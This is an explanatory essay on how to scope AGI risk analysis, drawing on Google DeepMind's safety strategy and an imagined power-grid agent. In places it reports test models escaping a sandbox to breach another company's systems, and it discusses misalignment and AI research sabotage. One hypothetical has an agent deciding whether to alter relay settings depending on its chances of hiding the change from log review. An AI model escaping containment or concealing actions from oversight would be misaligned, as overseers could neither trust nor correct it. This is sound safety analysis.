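# Frameworks for Scoping Risk Analysis of Artificial General Intelligence

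## What AGI risk analysis is and what scoping it means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. AGI risk analysis is the attempt to work out in advance how such systems could cause harm, how likely and how large that harm would be, and which dangers to deal with first. AI companies use it to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and governments use it to decide what to regulate. Its methods come largely from the older fields of nuclear power, aerospace, computer security and defence planning.

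A risk analyst normally starts by setting the scope, which defines the systems, harms, causes and period the analysis covers, and what it leaves out. The analyst then identifies the ways harm could arise, examines how each would unfold, estimates its likelihood and severity, ranks the results, and revises them as evidence comes in. In an established industry, setting the scope is mostly routine. Someone assessing a chemical plant has the drawings, knows where the site ends, and can look up how often a given type of valve has failed.

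An analyst of AGI has no such drawings, because the system does not yet exist in final form. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), a paper on how lawmakers should decide what a rule covers, explains that the technical approach behind AGI will very likely shape both its risks and the remedies. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether today's approaches are sufficient to build AGI.

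There is also no accident record from which to estimate how often AGI would fail. The few incidents caused by today's AI agents do not give a failure rate for stronger models. One became public in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped from their sandbox and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes an "evidence dilemma": work on safeguards has to start before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary. The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, because waiting for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it would be unacceptable.

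Without a finished system or a record to study, the analyst has to start from a description of the system, usually a definition of AGI. These definitions differ a good deal.

### Definitions of AGI

Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of referring to something measurable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) lists its drawbacks. Some abilities that people count as intelligence have no clear market price, and a system may never do some of the valuable work it is capable of, for legal or social reasons.

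Their own proposal, also from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Calculator software | Crowd work by people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
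| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | The ChatGPT of 2023 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | "Competent AGI" |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | "Expert AGI" |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI" |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

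The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better on some of them. This unevenness matters for risk. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. The ability to do physical tasks adds to a system's generality but is not required. Definitions of AGI vary widely on this grid, with OpenAI's best matching Level 4 and many others Level 2.

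The framework's weak point is its generality axis. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass, only that the share is probably very high and less than 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer five grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues' framework has only two, "narrow" and "general". The objection seems fair, because a plausible product, such as an agent that is excellent at software, engineering and correspondence but poor at everything else, fits neither category.

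Surveys of experts use a third family of definitions, called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later regretted leaving "most" ambiguous, since it could mean most professions or the professions that most working people have. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues chose a stricter definition, machines that do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses machines that "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Wording alone may move the answers by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues obtained a median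 date of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, and could not explain the gap.

An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a system has no body and works only through a computer. It programs, drafts contracts and does engineering calculations better than 99% of professionals, and it is about as good at most other desk work. For simple jobs, it costs more than a junior clerk.

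- On the Levels of AGI grid this is a Level 4 system, and an analyst who uses the grid would study it as it stands.
- Under OpenAI's charter the answer depends on how much valuable work is physical, and on how far the system runs without supervision.
- Under Müller and Bostrom's definition it depends on the meaning of "most".
- Under the definition of Grace and colleagues it does not qualify, since it cannot wire a house and sometimes costs more than a person. Their definition puts a later system under analysis, one that probably includes robots, and with it a longer list of physical harms.
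- Under the 2022 survey definition the thing to analyse is no single system at all. It is all the machines in an economy taken together.

More recent work tries to profile a system's abilities instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a glaring weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten faculties of its own and compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. This is a different and often easier standard than the skilled adults of the Levels grid, though both frameworks come from Google DeepMind. Burnell and colleagues also argue for testing the whole system,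 including its instructions and tools, because testing the model alone reveals little about how the product will behave. That seems right for risk analysis, but they acknowledge that the same model then looks more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI can mean different events by its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, separates three stages. Capability exists once some system, probably inside the company that developed it, meets the definition. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and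 an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable system might speed up its own adoption.

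Different risks arise at different stages. A labour ministry can track the economic effects and adjust, but somebody worried about cyberattacks has to look at the first stage, since one copy of the system in the wrong hands may be enough to cause one. Sarma and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion may arrive before AGI, however it is defined. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI has no clear finish line, because abilities arrive unevenly. A system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it lacks an unrelated skill, such as folding clothes. The paper argues that policy should follow three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

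This is good advice for triggering safeguards, but it is less complete for scoping an analysis. Part of what worries people about AGI is the combination of abilities in one system, which a list of separate abilities can miss.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

How to define AGI became a practical question in September 2026. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

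Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections to OpenAI's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim because she saw no stable definition of AGI to judge Astra against. She also asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

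AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. The review's figures show how much an assessment depends on what is counted as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. At about the same time, OpenAI presented a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had formalised and verified it, so the result is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together more than of what Astra can do alone.

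OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI before acting on its risks. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" cybersecurity threshold of its own safety framework. According to Fried, that means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

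The same disagreement had come up the year before, over the Google DeepMind strategy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, objected that AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, also reports Google's reply that the approach and its safeguards can apply to more than one definition, and that a strict one is not central to the argument. The reply is persuasive about the safeguards, since restricting access to a model that can break into protected networks makes sense whatever one calls the model. But it does not really answer Khlaaf's point about evaluation. Anyone who claims that safeguards are adequate for AGI has to say which system they are adequate for, and Shah and colleagues do pick one, at Level 4 of the grid.

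A usable scope therefore has to be more specific than the word "AGI". It should state what the system can do, which tools and permissions it has, how much it does without asking for approval, and which of RAND's stages the analysis covers.

### Basic terms and the power-grid case

Three terms come up throughout the field. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a transmission line carrying more current than it can bear on a hot day. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular actor, human or AI, could use particular capabilities to cause harm. A scenario is a consistent description of a possible future, which planners use to test plans rather than to make predictions.

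An electricity grid is a convenient test case for these ideas. Shah and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In a fuller, imagined version of that case, the company that operates a regional transmission grid serving about four million people licenses the computer-bound system described above from an outside developer and uses it in its control room.

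The agent reads live grid measurements, weather and demand forecasts, maintenance records and staff email. It drafts the next day's schedule of which power stations will run. On request, it writes switching plans, the ordered steps for taking a line out of service, and it can write and run code on an engineering workstation. It may also adjust the output of generators and batteries by a few per cent on its own. It cannot open or close the main circuit breakers unless an operator confirms the command.

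Two operators and a shift engineer supervise the agent around the clock, and the engineer approves the daily schedule. A small team at the grid company reviews the agent's logs once a week. The developer monitors the model for misuse but does not see the grid data. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability. In their terms, the agent is a "consultant" for switching plans and fully autonomous for the small adjustments. They associate the first arrangement with over-trust and the second with misalignment, in which an AI works against its developer's intent. The agent therefore brings both kinds of risk, and the grid company could change the mix by altering the agent's permissions without changing the model.

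Several protections would exist even without the agent. Relays in the substations disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Operating rules require the grid to survive the loss of any single line or generator, and if the grid's frequency falls too far, automatic switches cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. The company has added a software filter that rejects commands outside set limits. The operators can also shut the agent off and return to the older control software, and they practise this twice a year. The relays act independently of the agent, but the agent can read their settings and helps the engineers update them.

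## Which risks to address now and which to defer

After describing the system, an analyst decides which of its dangers deserve work now. Shah and colleagues give an unusually explicit rule for this in Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety strategy, sorting risks by whether anyone can foresee how the capability behind them would arise. The rule is for a company that develops AI, and some of its results would be odd for anyone else.

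### Why waiting fails for severe harm

For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases its product in stages, looks for trouble through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and adds safeguards against the problems that occur. A rule written earlier, for an imagined problem, may remove benefits without reducing harm. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains and did not make flying less safe.

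This strategy depends on learning from early accidents, but when the potential harm is severe, even the first accident may be unacceptable. For example, Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule out that possibility by theoretical analysis.

Shah and colleagues place a fatal self-driving car crash below the threshold for severe harm, because ordinary cars kill people regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity above it. They leave everything in between to society's judgement, including the blackouts in the power-grid case. A two-day blackout for four million people would probably kill some of them, but it is doubtful that it would "significantly harm humanity". A blackout of several weeks is more likely to qualify, as is an attack on many grids that all use the same agent. An analyst who used DeepMind's threshold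 without first deciding where it lies could leave out most of the harms the grid company fears.

Precaution also has drawbacks, which are the other half of the evidence dilemma. Safeguards based on limited evidence are more likely to cause harm, and researchers may spend years on a safeguard that proves infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

### The address-or-defer rule

Under the proposed middle course, the analyst either addresses each risk now, by naming specific research and safeguards, or defers it until there is more evidence about the capability behind it. A risk is a candidate for deferral if no foreseeable improvement would make it plausible, although some later improvement might. Shah and colleagues favor waiting in such cases because safeguards are much easier to design once it is clear how the capability works, and because some of the worries will prove unfounded. Waiting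 is safe only if there is some warning before the capability arrives. They expect such warning, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else.

To judge which risks are foreseeable, they use Level 4 of the Levels of AGI grid, limited to non-physical tasks, as a reference system. They treat this as an illustration, since different harms require different capabilities and don't all appear at a single level. They also consider only foundation models (large general-purpose models) that acquire their abilities through gradient descent, the standard training method of small repeated corrections. The grid agent fits this description.

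They then group risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, means harm, because that largely determines which safeguards will work. In misuse, a user causes harm on purpose, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" here covers any cause that lies in the model or its training, even one the model could not put into words. In a mistake, the cause lies in surroundings the AI had no information about. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

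From the control room these can look identical. Suppose a transmission line burns out after the agent overloads it.

- If the maintenance record was missing, the agent made a mistake.
- If training had rewarded low running costs so heavily that the agent learned to discount maintenance warnings, this is misalignment, though there was no plot.
- If an intruder posing as an engineer asked for the overload, it is misuse.
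- If the agents of several neighbouring companies each stayed within their limits but together pushed too much power onto the line, the risk is structural.

The four areas overlap and do not cover everything, as Shah and colleagues say themselves. The scope they arrive at looks like this:

| Risk or capability | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | In scope | Early signs of dangerous capabilities already exist, such as finding new software vulnerabilities |
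| Misalignment | In scope | A main source of severe risk, and one that technical work by developers can reduce |
| Chatbots, reasoning models and agents | In scope | The same methods of oversight apply to all; agents also need limits on their tools |
| Superhuman concepts and skills | In scope | With AI assistance, people can probably oversee a moderately stronger system |
| AI that does AI research much as people do | In scope | Foreseeable; sabotage of the research is a form of misalignment |
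| AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) | Deferred | Not expected in the foreseeable future |
| AI that speeds up capability research far more than safety research | Deferred | The remedy depends on what future systems are good at |
| Goal drift | Deferred | Models learned too weakly while working on a task |
| Superintelligence | Deferred | Nobody yet knows which further capabilities it would have |
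| Mistakes | Excluded | Ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary |
| Structural risks | Excluded | Each needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution |

An analyst who defers a risk should return to it when the evidence about the capability behind it changes, whereas excluding a risk sets no such trigger and relies on other people or methods to deal with it.

Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because they argue that existing engineering practice already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and that defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop an accident. They allow for two exceptions. An AI system might invent a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might use AI where one error is catastrophic. For other mistakes, they suggest making AI more capable, keeping it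 out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it gradually, and using "shields", such as the grid company's software filter, that check each action before it takes effect.

This choice is reasonable for a developer concerned with harm to humanity, but the grid company should not copy it. The company's engineers will probably see many more mistakes than deliberate attempts to cause harm, and DeepMind is relying on their safety engineering.

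### The five assumptions

Shah and colleagues base these choices on five assumptions about how AGI will develop.

1. The current approach continues. Learning and search, fed by more computing power ("compute"), more data and better algorithms, remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. Safeguards should therefore fit today's training methods. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and an analysis by Sevilla and colleagues found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was technically feasible by 2030. If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance but so does the danger. If a different approach takes over, many of the plans no longer apply.
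2. There is no human ceiling, so AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the best people. The top chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, a gap that implies an expected score of 98.8% for the program. It follows that people cannot supervise such systems unaided, and that AI will have to help with the checking. DeepMind calls this amplified oversight.
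3. Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. The plan therefore favours "anytime" safeguards, which a developer could install at short notice, and leaves out foundational research that might take many years to pay off.
4. Progress may accelerate, because AI that automates research could speed up its own improvement. Safety researchers would then have to hand more of their own work to AI.
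5. Progress is approximately continuous: general capabilities do not jump far when the inputs grow gradually. Developers can then test their safeguards as they go and prepare for the next few sizes of model, without having to be ready for arbitrarily powerful ones.

The first assumption is less strict than it sounds. Samuel Albanie, who worked mostly on this part of the paper, discussed it in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He said that uploading human brains would break the assumption, but abandoning the transformer, the network design behind current language models, would not.

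The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025) that DeepMind makes a sixth assumption, which comes up only in its discussion of misuse. DeepMind expects dangerous capabilities to appear in frontier models built by a few central developers. If these capabilities came instead from combining many easily copied parts, a safeguard on any one part would be useless, because an attacker could rebuild that part without the safeguard.

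Deferral depends most on continuity. If capabilities can jump, a deferred risk may arrive before anybody has started on its safeguard.

### Approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements in AI models on three conditions. The jumps must not be so large that a model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. They must be infrequent enough for developers to mount an emergency response to each. They must also not be too general, because a model that suddenly improves at one skill will usually still be limited by its other skills. The paper does not quantify the last two conditions, so it would be hard to say exactly when they had failed.

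Some of the evidence comes from other technologies. When thousands of researchers work to improve a technology, the work divides into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one tends to leave the others as bottlenecks. People who searched history for exceptions found several jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, but judged the chance of one in AI to be fairly low.

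The evidence from AI is more direct. Owen found in 2024 that one can predict scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using experiments with a twentieth of its compute. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps are no larger than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test that researchers had picked because it misled language models. Both jumps followed roughly a tenfold increase in training compute or more, which is a bigger step than developers usually take at once.

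This is decent evidence against a sudden leap in everything, but weaker support for precise planning, because 20 points is a wide margin. If the forecast for the next model is 60%, the result could be 40% or 80%, so a developer who plans to add a safeguard at 70% cannot tell whether the next model will need it.

Some jumps also come from how researchers score performance. Suppose a grid switching plan has ten steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan is right is *p*¹⁰.

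| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of a fully correct ten-step plan |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The agent improves steadily when scored on correct steps, but jumps from useless to fairly dependable when scored on correct plans. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests involved all-or-nothing or multiple-choice scores, which can have this effect. Shah and colleagues are careful not to rely on this too much. I think they are right in the case of the grid, because the control room needs correct plans, and researchers often find the smooth measure only after the jump has happened.

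Most of the studies also vary the size of the model but keep the software around it fixed, so they don't measure the substantial ability that better tools or a new way of prompting can add for little compute. If outsiders discover such a method, everyone who uses an already released model suddenly has abilities that no one has tested for safety.

The continuity assumption also relates capabilities to inputs such as research effort, not to calendar time. If AI systems start doing AI research, the amount of research could multiply within weeks, and capabilities with it, without refuting the assumption, even though progress would look like a sudden jump. Albanie told Filan that a developer would cope by continually measuring how good its models are at research, forecasting how far its existing safeguards will hold, and repeating its checks at shorter and shorter intervals. AI would have to do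 much of this work. If the checks could not keep up, progress would have to stop.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough picture of progress in 2026. The software company MindStudio reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index in September. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, published by Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, put that record at 169 and the new one, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or two to three points every two months, so a five-point gain in that time was faster than the trend. It was still a modest step on a broad measure, as one would expect under DeepMind's assumption. A proper test of that assumption would require the compute and research effort behind each model, but the index plots scores against dates.

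### Goal drift and the ARC-AGI results

Goal drift is a change in an AI system's goals caused by what it learns while in use. A system that learns quickly may revise its basic concepts, which changes the meaning of goals stated in those concepts. The grid agent, for example, has instructions to keep enough capacity in reserve. After months of experience, it might conclude that disconnecting customers is a cheaper form of reserve than keeping power stations idle. Safety tests on the newly installed agent would not have revealed this.

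Shah and colleagues deferred this risk for three reasons. First, the reasoning that models do while working on a task seemed much too weak to overturn their concepts. Second, earlier work by Ajeya Cotra had suggested that AI would lag behind people for a long time at meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and the paper noted that the ARC-AGI benchmark tests this skill. Third, network designs at the time sacrificed some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning to make training faster. Shah and colleagues kept in scope the related problem of a model that learns the wrong goal in training and shows it only in new situations.

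ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the competition built around it, states that at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. Early models scored almost nothing, but by March 2026 the leading ones scored about 83% to 85%, according to figures collected by IntuitionLabs. In the competition, which uses systems that run offline, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the benchmark.

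ARC-AGI-3 is closer to learning on the job, since it puts the system into an unfamiliar game without stating the rules or the goal. The best score in about June 2026 was 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with the reasoning adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, or 100% with the adapter. The Brazilian site TecStudio reported both the perfect score and users' complaints about the model's faults in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

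*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game instead of trying everything, and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency.

One reason for the deferral no longer holds, at least on the measure DeepMind chose. Shah and colleagues wrote that developers should keep watching this skill to notice when goal drift became more plausible, so by their standard the deferral is due for review. Mowshowitz already suspected in 2025 that they were wrong to expect no goal drift soon.

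This does not show that Astra's goals drift. Working out the rules of a game is very different from revising the concepts that define one's own goals, and the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the advance seemed genuine but that nobody knew how robust it was. He also complained that little is known about how the system works, which makes the argument from network design hard to check. Testing for drift directly would be more useful than another puzzle score. The grid company could give the same scheduling decisions to a fresh copy of the agent and to one with three months of accumulated notes, and look for differences that the notes do not justify.

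The results also bear on continuity. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", and a rise from 1.5% to 62.7% in about three months is close to what the first condition rules out. But other models may have scored between those figures, and this is only one benchmark. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is more troubling for a planner because it comes from the software around the model and needed no new training. Shah and colleagues had warned about this gap in the evidence.

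### Objections to the scope

Mowshowitz accepts most of DeepMind's assumptions but calls continuity "scary as all hell". He argues that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps to outsiders, and he expects bigger ones once AI speeds up AI research. He also argues that even if ability grows smoothly, a strategy that was not worth trying can become worthwhile at some threshold, and the risk then appears all at once. For example, a misaligned grid agent might leave the relays alone if it had a 30% chance of hiding a changed setting from the weekly log review, but might change one if the chance were 95%.

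DeepMind's paper treats thresholds as the best argument against continuous progress, but argues that other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress discontinuously. This is a fair answer about capabilities, but it does not address behaviour. An analyst who accepts continuity may still need to ask at what level of skill a harmful strategy becomes advantageous to an AI system.

Mowshowitz does not object to planning mainly for gradual progress, but he wants a second, rougher plan in case that assumption fails. It would settle in advance who can order a halt and what happens afterwards. Albanie's answer that progress would stop makes such a plan more necessary, because a company would be halting its most valuable project under competitive pressure. Shah and colleagues themselves say that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead.

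Another objection, made in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), is that reducing one of the two risks DeepMind does address may increase the other. Techniques that make an AI follow instructions reliably also make it more useful to a would-be dictator, and someone with enough access can use the same techniques to replace its original goals. The paper considers a system far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. This is well above Level 4, so the danger of one group dominating everyone else is less immediate for DeepMind's reference system.

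They also describe ways to avoid the trade-off. In principle, an AI could serve everyone's interests, which would leave no one for it to be turned against. In practice, they put more hope in governance and in robustness, which makes a model's behaviour harder to subvert. Independent risk assessments, clear liability and less racing between developers should reduce one risk without raising the other. DeepMind's own plan includes access restrictions, monitoring and protection against model theft, so it does not rely on alignment alone. The trade-off is still a good reason to check how every safeguard affects both risks.

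Their paper also draws attention to a gap in the four areas. DeepMind defines misuse and misalignment as harm *against* the developer's intent. If the developer intends harm, or a government forces it to cause harm, an AI that obediently carries out the plan fits none of the four areas. It is neither misused nor misaligned, it is not making a mistake, and the harm is not structural because a single party is responsible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario. The grid company licenses its agent from an outside developer, so it should include this scenario in its analysis. The relays and the operators who confirm breaker commands would be its protection, since the developer's own safeguards would not help.

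The last objection is that structural risks can be as severe as any others. The main example is gradual disempowerment, a term from Kulveit and colleagues. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe it, competition and failures of coordination lead people to hand over control to AI bit by bit, until society's institutions no longer respond to human needs or decisions. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI disobeying.

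A small version of this could happen on the grid. The agent does well, so the company stops replacing the operators who retire. The company comes to see its twice-yearly return to the old control software as an expense, then treats it as a formality, and eventually stops doing it. Neighbouring companies do the same to keep their prices down. After ten years there has been no incident to investigate, but nobody can run the region's grid without the agent, so switching it off is no longer a real option.

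Shah and colleagues do not dispute that structural harms are serious, but leave them out because they need tailored solutions, often new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to provide. By their definition, structural harm also unfolds slowly enough that, in principle, there is time to counteract it. They also call governance at least as important as their technical work. These reasons justify the exclusion in a developer's technical plan, but if a government copied the same scope, no one would be left to address the problem. The slow pace also offers less protection than it seems to, because each step makes the next harder to reverse. Mowshowitz adds that the same thing can happen to one person, who defers to an AI's advice until they have little independent judgement left, and that a category built around many interacting parties does not really cover this.

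Harm can also build up across AI systems. One AI might get dangerous help from another, or collect it in harmless-looking pieces from several companies' products. Albanie told Filan that DeepMind's approach does not explicitly handle the piecemeal case, and that he expected much more work on it as capabilities improve. The risk of harm across systems becomes a practical concern for the grid company once its agent starts exchanging messages with the agents of power stations and neighbouring grids.

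## How timelines and the speed of progress change the order of analysis

After choosing which risks to address, an analyst has to decide which to work on first. The order depends on how bad each harm would be, how soon the capability behind it may arrive, and how long it takes to develop and install a safeguard (the mitigation lead time). A new forecast can therefore change the order even if nobody has learned anything new about the harms.

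### A worked example of lead times

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives *T* years from now, and *T* follows an exponential distribution with median *m*. The chance that the capability is still absent after *t* years is then 2^(−*t*/*m*), which is one half after *m* years and one quarter after 2*m* years.

A safeguard takes *L* years to build. If work starts today it is ready in year *L*, and if work starts a year late it is ready in year *L* + 1. The delay matters only if the capability arrives between those two dates, so for a harm of severity *S*:

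cost of starting a year late = *S* × P(*L* < *T* < *L* + 1) = *S* × (2^(−*L*/*m*) − 2^(−(*L*+1)/*m*))

On the power grid, risk A might be an intruder who poses as an engineer and gives the agent orders. This risk has a severity of 1, and stronger identity checks take two years to install. Risk B might be the region's dependence on the agent. It has a severity of 2, and training enough people to run the grid without the agent takes eight years.

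| Median arrival | Cost of delay, risk A (*L* = 2, *S* = 1) | Cost of delay, risk B (*L* = 8, *S* = 2) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.146 | 0.037 | A |
| 6 years | 0.087 | 0.087 | Tie |
| 15 years | 0.041 | 0.062 | B |

With a median of two years, there is a 94% chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard for B is ready, even if work starts today. Delaying that work by a year raises the chance only slightly. With a median of 15 years, the chance is only 31%, and B comes first because it is more severe.

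The low figure for B means that this safeguard is probably too slow, not that B is unimportant, so the company should look for a faster one. If it found an equally good safeguard that took three years, the cost of delay at a two-year median would be 0.207, and B would come first again.

The model omits a lot. Its exponential distribution assumes that, as long as the capability has not arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same, whereas most forecasters expect that chance to rise for a while. The model also assumes that a safeguard gives no protection until it is finished and complete protection afterwards. It leaves out the cost of safeguards, the possibility of speeding one up with more money or help from AI, and the option of working on both at once. It also ignores what an analyst might learn by waiting, which is the main argument for deferring a risk.

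### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The medians in the example are close to those real forecasters give. Forecasters' estimates have changed a lot in a few years.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median around 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | Machines that beat people at every task | Median 2060 |
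| The same survey, repeated | 2023 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | Early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's own easier criteria | About 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
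| Sentinel, a forecasting group | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The first four rows come from RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues. Nextgov/FCW reported Sentinel's estimate, previously 2031, in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). The survey median of 2047 comes from answers researchers gave in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so it is best treated as a historical figure, though people still quote it as the view of the field. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away in October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

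In the worked example, risk A ranks first under Sentinel's date, while risk B ranks first under the 2047 median. The Metaculus date is close to the date at which the two risks tie. So a grid company could reverse its priorities just by trusting a different forecaster.

Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift in AGI forecasts towards earlier dates as a robust signal, along with the growth of computing power and investment, but specific dates as a weak one. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it is a single event that had not happened when they wrote. In an older analysis of 95 predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Past forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast, though the dataset behind that finding is small.

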